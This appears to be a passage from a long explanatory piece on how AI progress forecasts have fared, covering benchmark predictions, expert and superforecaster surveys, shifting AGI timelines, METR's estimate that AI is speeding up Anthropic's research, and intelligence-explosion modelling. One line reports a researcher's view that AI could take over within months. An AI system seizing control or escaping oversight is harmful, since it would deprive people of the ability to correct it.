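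### A score that came three years early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests, each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. On MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics contests, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Google published a score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*.

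If Google had published a day later, the forecasters' prediction for MATH that year would have been much closer. But they also underestimated progress by a wide margin on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, where they expected 57% and the best model scored about 68%. Of the four benchmarks, they overestimated progress only on the one that tests whether image-recognition programs can correctly identify pictures designed to fool them.

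Other people had expected even less. Steinhardt was surprised that anyone predicted 50% by 2025, and at least one person told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. He also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record. They gave about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would beat the one Google reached in 2022.

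Some forecasters quickly became more accurate. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6%, near the middle of the range he had predicted a year earlier, and that the Metaculus crowd forecast was about as accurate as his. The Hypermind forecasters were right about MATH this time but were again far too low on MMLU.

### Superforecasters against experts

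The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in AI or other fields, or superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record of predicting events. They made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

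| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that anyone would have scored by answering 50%. These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they all came from language models improving faster than people expected.

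Both groups of forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but the real price was $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. Their pessimism about AI therefore needs a more specific explanation than general caution. One possible explanation is that benchmark scores rise slowly at first and then very fast.

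The experts' greater accuracy on AI is also weak evidence about whose long-range views to trust. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought the century would be. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

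### The Millennium Prize problems

For its later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute puts new questions to a standing group of experts. In August and September 2025 it asked them when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved one. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

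OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over a thousand AI researchers had answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median date was about 2054. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel and had a reputation for expecting fast progress, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

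Some panellists gave low answers for procedural reasons. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award of the prize, and several panellists thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter still, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. That date could turn out to be right for journal publication, even though the mathematics came much sooner. Procedure can't explain an error of 28 years, though. Many panellists with low forecasts said that AI would need a different design or a kind of creativity it did not have.

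The panel also underestimated the pace of progress in software. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, it forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, a stricter version of METR's time horizon. The best model's horizon on this measure was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

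### Forecasters who followed AI closely

People who already expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts. At the end of 2024, 421 of them answered a survey about AI progress in 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

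| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
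| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents came close on most of the benchmarks and overestimated one. They came close on FrontierMath partly because OpenAI announced a model that scored about 24% while the survey was still open. They did worse outside the benchmarks, expecting about three times as much public concern as there was and little more than half the actual revenue. The survey used an outdated starting figure for revenue, but even from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected would have given only $19.2 billion.

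Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-range forecasts as those who expected it later. As in the tournament, short-range accuracy was not associated with any particular long-range view.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third of the 421. She had overestimated nearly every benchmark and, like the others, badly underestimated revenue. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest time horizon, at the usual 50% success rate, was then just under five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth had been faster, she forecast 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40.

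A month later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR's November estimate was about 40 hours. At the growth rate METR reported, the best models would reach roughly 50 hours by the new year, so her first forecast was too low and 100 hours now looks too high. However, METR's newer tasks differ slightly from the ones she had in mind.

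A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was also surprised twice. The forecaster wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that two models had exceeded expectations at the end of 2025, and that the next models did so again even after the forecaster had raised those expectations.

Cotra also gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, so she expected about five successes. In August she scored the tasks early on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. AI had finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the mathematical olympiad, and it could probably write a passable visual novel. She also counted a harder task, a publishable mathematics paper, as "beaten in spirit" because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though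 it might not be able to write up the results well. That makes about four of the expected five with more than four months left, and she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Progress was very uneven across the ten. AI was far ahead of her forecast in mathematics, but no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and she could not find a clear case of one organising a child's birthday party. The two AI models gave different answers on whether an AI had already organised such a party without anyone reporting it.

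### How the long-range dates moved

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers about human-level AI several times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers answered. The table gives the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, according to the pooled answers.

| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | All occupations fully automatable |
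|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks had hardly moved in the six years before its 13-year jump, which followed the release of ChatGPT. Some of the shift may be due to a change in who answered, because the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two and had about four times as many respondents.

Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved much further, from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026, according to O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues' *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). On 152 AI questions that had resolved, the Metaculus crowd did significantly better than chance but worse than it does on other subjects, according to Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). None of those questions was as hard to define as the one about the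 first general AI system.

Forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, who generally adopted later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in 2026. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast for the automation of AI research earlier, to 2027. These changes do not show whether the latest dates are right, only that the forecasters no longer believe their old ones.

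### What a change of wording does

In the table of surveys, the dates in the second column are 69 to 104 years later than those in the first, though the two should be nearly the same. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation should be automatable. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible. Rewording the question changed the answer five times as much as the passage of a year that included ChatGPT's release.

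The preceding questions may partly explain why researchers gave later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks. In the 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers given the occupations version were first asked to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a later date than someone asked about "tasks" in general.

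Even the single year that people quote from these surveys depends partly on the analyst's choices. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each researcher's three pairs and then combines the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement.

In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AGI by 2050, while the Metaculus forecast was 2032. LEAP uses a demanding definition, under which a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The headline date of 2050 also assumes that AGI will arrive this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI is as likely as not moves to the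 late 2050s. That is when the conditional probability, which the panel put at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, reaches 62.5%, and 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls Metaculus's definition of AGI both too strict and too loose, because it requires robotics but not long independent projects or new scientific ideas. The forecast also depends on who answers, and Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. When 33 superforecasters considered the same definition in 2022, they gave only a 25% chance that it would be met by 2048.

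The Forecasting Research Institute once asked LEAP's panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", then misreported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero. After a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025) complained about the presentation, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

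### Company leaders' dates

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of LEAP's forecasts "fall far short" of what the leaders of AI companies have been predicting. In late 2024, Elon Musk suggested that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). Musk gave no test for this, but on any ordinary reading it did not happen. Two weeks after the deadline, Cotra wrote that if an AI company fired all its technical staff and left the research to AI, progress would "basically grind to a halt".

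Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. His forecast does not expire until the end of 2027.

Older promises have also gone unmet. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions includes investor Vinod Khosla's 2012 claim that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car programme, said in 2015 that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. The archive also lists Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 statement that Facebook aimed to surpass people at seeing, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. He called that a goal, so it is harsh to count it as a forecast.

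Todd thinks the leaders' forecasts have recently been the least wrong. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18, or up to three times as long. The Navier–Stokes problem fits this rule. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI solved it first, after 20 months. By the same rule, Musk's one-year forecast could take three years, until late 2027, so it is too soon to dismiss it. But the rule is based on a year and a half in which AI progress sped up, and it doesn't help in judging Khosla's ten-year forecast about doctors, which ran out in 2022.

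### Sceptics' limits

Optimists tend to forecast dates, which are easy to hold against them. Sceptics more often name something that AI can't do, and AI has soon done several of those things. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about those problems. OpenAI's solution came 15 months later. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted great advances in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

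AI's own forecasting ability allows a fair comparison, because an optimist and a sceptic both predicted when it would match that of the best human forecasters. The election forecaster Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best AI forecasters equalled or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, so Cowen was right.

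Few sceptics have conceded as plainly as Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster who now also works with an AI forecasting company. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people, and he suspected that they might be the wrong tool for the job. He withdrew this a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because models had begun to solve open mathematical problems. His original statement was probably true when he made it, but he was wrong to treat a gap between models and people as evidence about what models could become. Dreyfus made the same mistake about chess.

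Sceptics have a better record on the economy. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now. Todd expected the same, and says AI has not had such an effect.

### Do abilities come early and effects late?

These results suggest that AI's measurable abilities arrive sooner than forecast, while the broad changes people predict for work and society arrive later. Mathematics is an example of the first, and doctors and drivers are examples of the second. But most of the ability forecasts came from researchers and superforecasters, while most of the unmet promises about work and society came from executives and investors. The pattern could therefore reflect a difference between cautious forecasters and people with something to sell.

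A better test compares what the same people said about both. The 421 respondents were roughly right about benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. In 2025 Cotra was too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue, the reverse of the pattern. Todd was too low on benchmarks and right about output and jobs. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Panellists also expected people to be using AI for about 4% of their work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

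So spending on AI and use of it, which are economic effects, have also come earlier than forecast. The changes that have come late, or not at all, mostly require other people to reorganise. A customer can start paying for an AI model in a few minutes, whereas a hospital has to change its procedures and perhaps persuade a regulator before software replaces a doctor's work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, giving the example of self-driving cars, which must win approval in one city after another. This version of the distinction fits the record better, although it rests on few cases and was drawn after the results were known.

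The scored forecasts may also exaggerate how much sooner AI's abilities have arrived than forecasters expected. A forecast can be scored only if its question has a clear answer, and Cotra points out that tasks which are easy to specify are also easier for AI. There has been far less opportunity to test whether forecasts about hard-to-define work are too early or too late.

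## Why do some forecasters now expect the decisive step in 2027?

For forecasters who follow Good's argument, the decisive step comes when AI systems do AI research better than people. Human researchers would then no longer limit the pace of progress, which might speed up sharply. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters, now called the AI Futures Project, published a scenario in which this happens during 2027. They then changed their forecast to later dates, moved it earlier several times, and by November 2026 had returned to 2027. Their main reason was a measurement of how fast one company is improving its models.

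### Three milestones and their dates

The group's forecasts concern three milestones. An automated coder is an AI so good that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

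In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a single year. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year, but it was not their median. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, give every other year less, and still have a median after 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, and the rest of the team's medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

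| Forecast made | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder, Eli Lifland's median | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | Intelligence explosion in 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Top-expert-dominating AI about 1.5 years earlier than in December |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
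| November 2026 | – | – | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

The Irish Examiner covered the December revision in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. It reported that AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, which was Lifland's view but slightly later than Kokotajlo's. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this figure to 75%.

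Two months later the dates moved forward again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including faster growth in METR's time horizons and a change in Kokotajlo's judgement about the threshold for an automated coder. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought such a coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At his new estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

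In August the group added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that all three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. Their ranges were still very wide, with Lifland giving a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

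In August, Kokotajlo forecast an automated coder for November 2027. The group's November forecast, also for 2027, was for a different milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo's own date for the researcher had become about a year earlier in those three months.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

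Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

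The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that unreleased internal models make it much harder to deny a lasting change in the pace of progress. Someone looking only at public models, he says, could see just a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A new training method can also cause an acceleration, and Epoch AI had linked an earlier acceleration to reasoning models.

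Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on companies for future access, and one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

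Anthropic also wrote, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. A company has legal reasons to be careful in such a filing, but it also has reasons to tell investors that its research is going fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

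### A result the model had almost ruled out

Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's two figures that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from their own model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

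They treated this mainly as evidence that the model had been too cautious. But a result that seemed so unlikely is also a reason to doubt the measurement, especially when the measurement depends so much on the method of analysis. If the true acceleration is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI is only 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

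The new estimate also implies that researchers are working far faster than before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, and that researchers speed up only the algorithms. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra put the initial speed-up at four to nine times. She raised this to about ten because ideas get harder to find, so researchers must keep speeding up to maintain the new pace.

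Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her result. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because her calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. On the same initial assumptions, an overall acceleration of 1.3 would require about twice as much labour, and an acceleration of 3 would require 16 to 25 times as much. Almost any figure the staff gave would have fallen between 2 and 25.

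There are also reasons to distrust the staff's figures. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Employees reported a fourfold gain in productivity last spring, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely, since AI would have to be as useful as having everyone think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

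### Six ways to reach a date

The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
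| Extend the rise in AI's usefulness per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software progress can sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The group used a version of the second method in August to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. The forecaster assumes that the gain in a programmer's speed from AI doubles at regular intervals. The gain is 1 if AI makes the programmer twice as fast, and 19 if it makes the programmer 20 times as fast. Kokotajlo started from a twofold speed-up, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to double 4.2 times, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

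He thought the present speed-up could be as low as 1.04, while Anthropic's April survey put it at 4. Starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. The gains above 1 (0.04 and 3) differ by a factor of 75, but the dates are only about two and a half years apart. As with Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, the assumption that growth will remain exponential matters more than the starting value.

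The last method gives the earliest date because it includes the further speed-up from automating research. When the group also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later. Several of the other methods ignore further automation, so their dates would be too late if it speeds up research.

Most of the dates fall within a year of one another, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own staff. To measure automation, Anthropic sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had taken over each, but published only the totals. An error in Anthropic's data would affect most of the table. Similar results in August also made the forecasters more confident, shortly before they concluded that their model was wrong.

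### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

The group's first method implies that progress at its present speed would be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, without a runaway process. Later progress depends on whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, the condition Yudkowsky stated by analogy with a chain reaction.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, tries to work out whether AI research meets a condition of this kind. Tadepalli imagines a company whose staff and computers stay the same. Its AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the company ends up waiting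 for people to finish the tasks that AI cannot do. If only capability improves, the same computers must handle more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

Progress therefore accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Tadepalli measures each by its return, which must be greater than 1. For efficiency, the return is

*r*_E = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

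These are continuous growth rates, equivalent to multiplying efficiency by about 2.5 and research staff by about 2.4 each year. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to keep the process going. The return for capability is

*r*_C = *ksg*/((1 − *σ*) × growth of research effort) = 3.45.

Here *g* is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, and *s* is the share of that growth that comes from better software (46%). The constant *k* sets how much of the remaining work AI takes over as the horizon lengthens. At Tadepalli's value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. *σ* measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another.

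Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range based on published estimates. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the efficiency return fell below 1. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development.

Most of the uncertainty he could trace to a single input came from efficiency growth. Published estimates of it range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, but knowing the growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none, although the graph of time horizons is the one people discuss most.

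The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could slow an explosion. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could speed one up and is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. METR's result is inconclusive because Anthropic's progress doubled while its staff and computing power were still growing. A return of 0.9 is compatible with a large speed-up that later fades.

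### Objections to the models and the milestones

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The scenario's forecasters had modeled time horizons with a curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Among other criticisms, titotal argued that they had given too little reason for choosing this curve.

Such a curve reaches infinity after ten times its first doubling time, wherever it starts. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and the goal is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting from one hour, the curve gets there in 27 months. Starting from one second, which is 3,600 times lower, it takes only nine months longer. With a constant doubling time of four months, the lower start would add almost four years. The choice of curve therefore produced much of the result that readers might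 have attributed to the data, as with the hyperbolas fitted to population and economic output.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that disagreement about this acceleration could produce "vastly different predictions". They preferred the method based on programmers' speed partly because it depends less on assumptions about it. Titotal's criticism therefore applies more strongly to the 2025 scenario than to the November forecast, whose main weakness is the quality of its evidence.

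Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They argue that how soon AI's effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. This is a good reason to expect a delay between top-expert-dominating AI and a transformed economy. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because an AI company controls how its own research is organised.

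They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This matters for the 2027 date because METR's estimate comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

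### Other forecasters, and the effect of a pause

Several prominent people now name dates close to the group's, though for different milestones. In October The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, so around 2028 or 2029. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to a November report by Digg. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a goal rather than a forecast.

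*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's assessment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Many people remain sceptical. Much of this shift followed a single assessment, so the new forecasts are not independent evidence for one another.

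The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. In the same post as their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies or governments followed that advice, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher even if the reasoning behind the forecast was sound. The condition could also be used to excuse a failed forecast, because people may disagree about whether a brief pause or a new regulation was "substantial". The rate of progress is a more direct test. If it fell back to its old level during 2027 while companies were still developing AI as fast as they could, that would cast serious doubt on the group's reasoning well before the forecast's deadline.

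## Why do forecasters keep placing the breakthrough just ahead?

The forecasts for 2027 follow seventy years of forecasts that put the breakthrough a few years or decades away. Critics have suggested that forecasters are afraid of dying, need money, want attention or misjudge their own projects. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others. The predicted date can also stay about twenty years away for decades without anyone having made a mistake.

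### Hoping to live long enough

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn 70, and the two matched every time. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine retold the story in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, and based a law on it, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Under this law, people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive within their own lifetimes, because they want to see it.

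Maes did not keep her data, so Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity himself. He assumed that each forecaster would live to 100, and half of them predicted that the Singularity would come within that lifetime. This is weak support for the law, because a 40-year-old could name any year in the next sixty and still fit it, and even so half the forecasters did not.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter version, in which the predicted date falls close to the forecaster's death. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of the predictions in their collection, and 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of that date. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about nine would have fallen that close.

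The law also implies that older people should name nearer dates, since they have less time left. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, almost zero. It would be close to −1 if everyone named the year of their own death.

AI Impacts suggests that the law might still hold for technologies that would save the forecaster directly, such as mind uploading. Life extension would also fit that description. Kurzweil, born in 1948, predicts longevity escape velocity in 2032, when he would be 84. But one person's predictions can't establish a law, and wishful thinking doesn't explain why people predict things they dread. The AI Futures Project, for example, named 2027 as the date for a development that it wants companies to postpone.

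### The comparison with prophecy

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traces the hope to early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he identified three features of that belief: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live in it. He finds all three in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. The two writers describe a body that learns slowly and then dies, a virtual world that replaces the physical one, and people who enter it by copying their minds into machines. Both also expect computers to simulate the dead well enough to bring them back.

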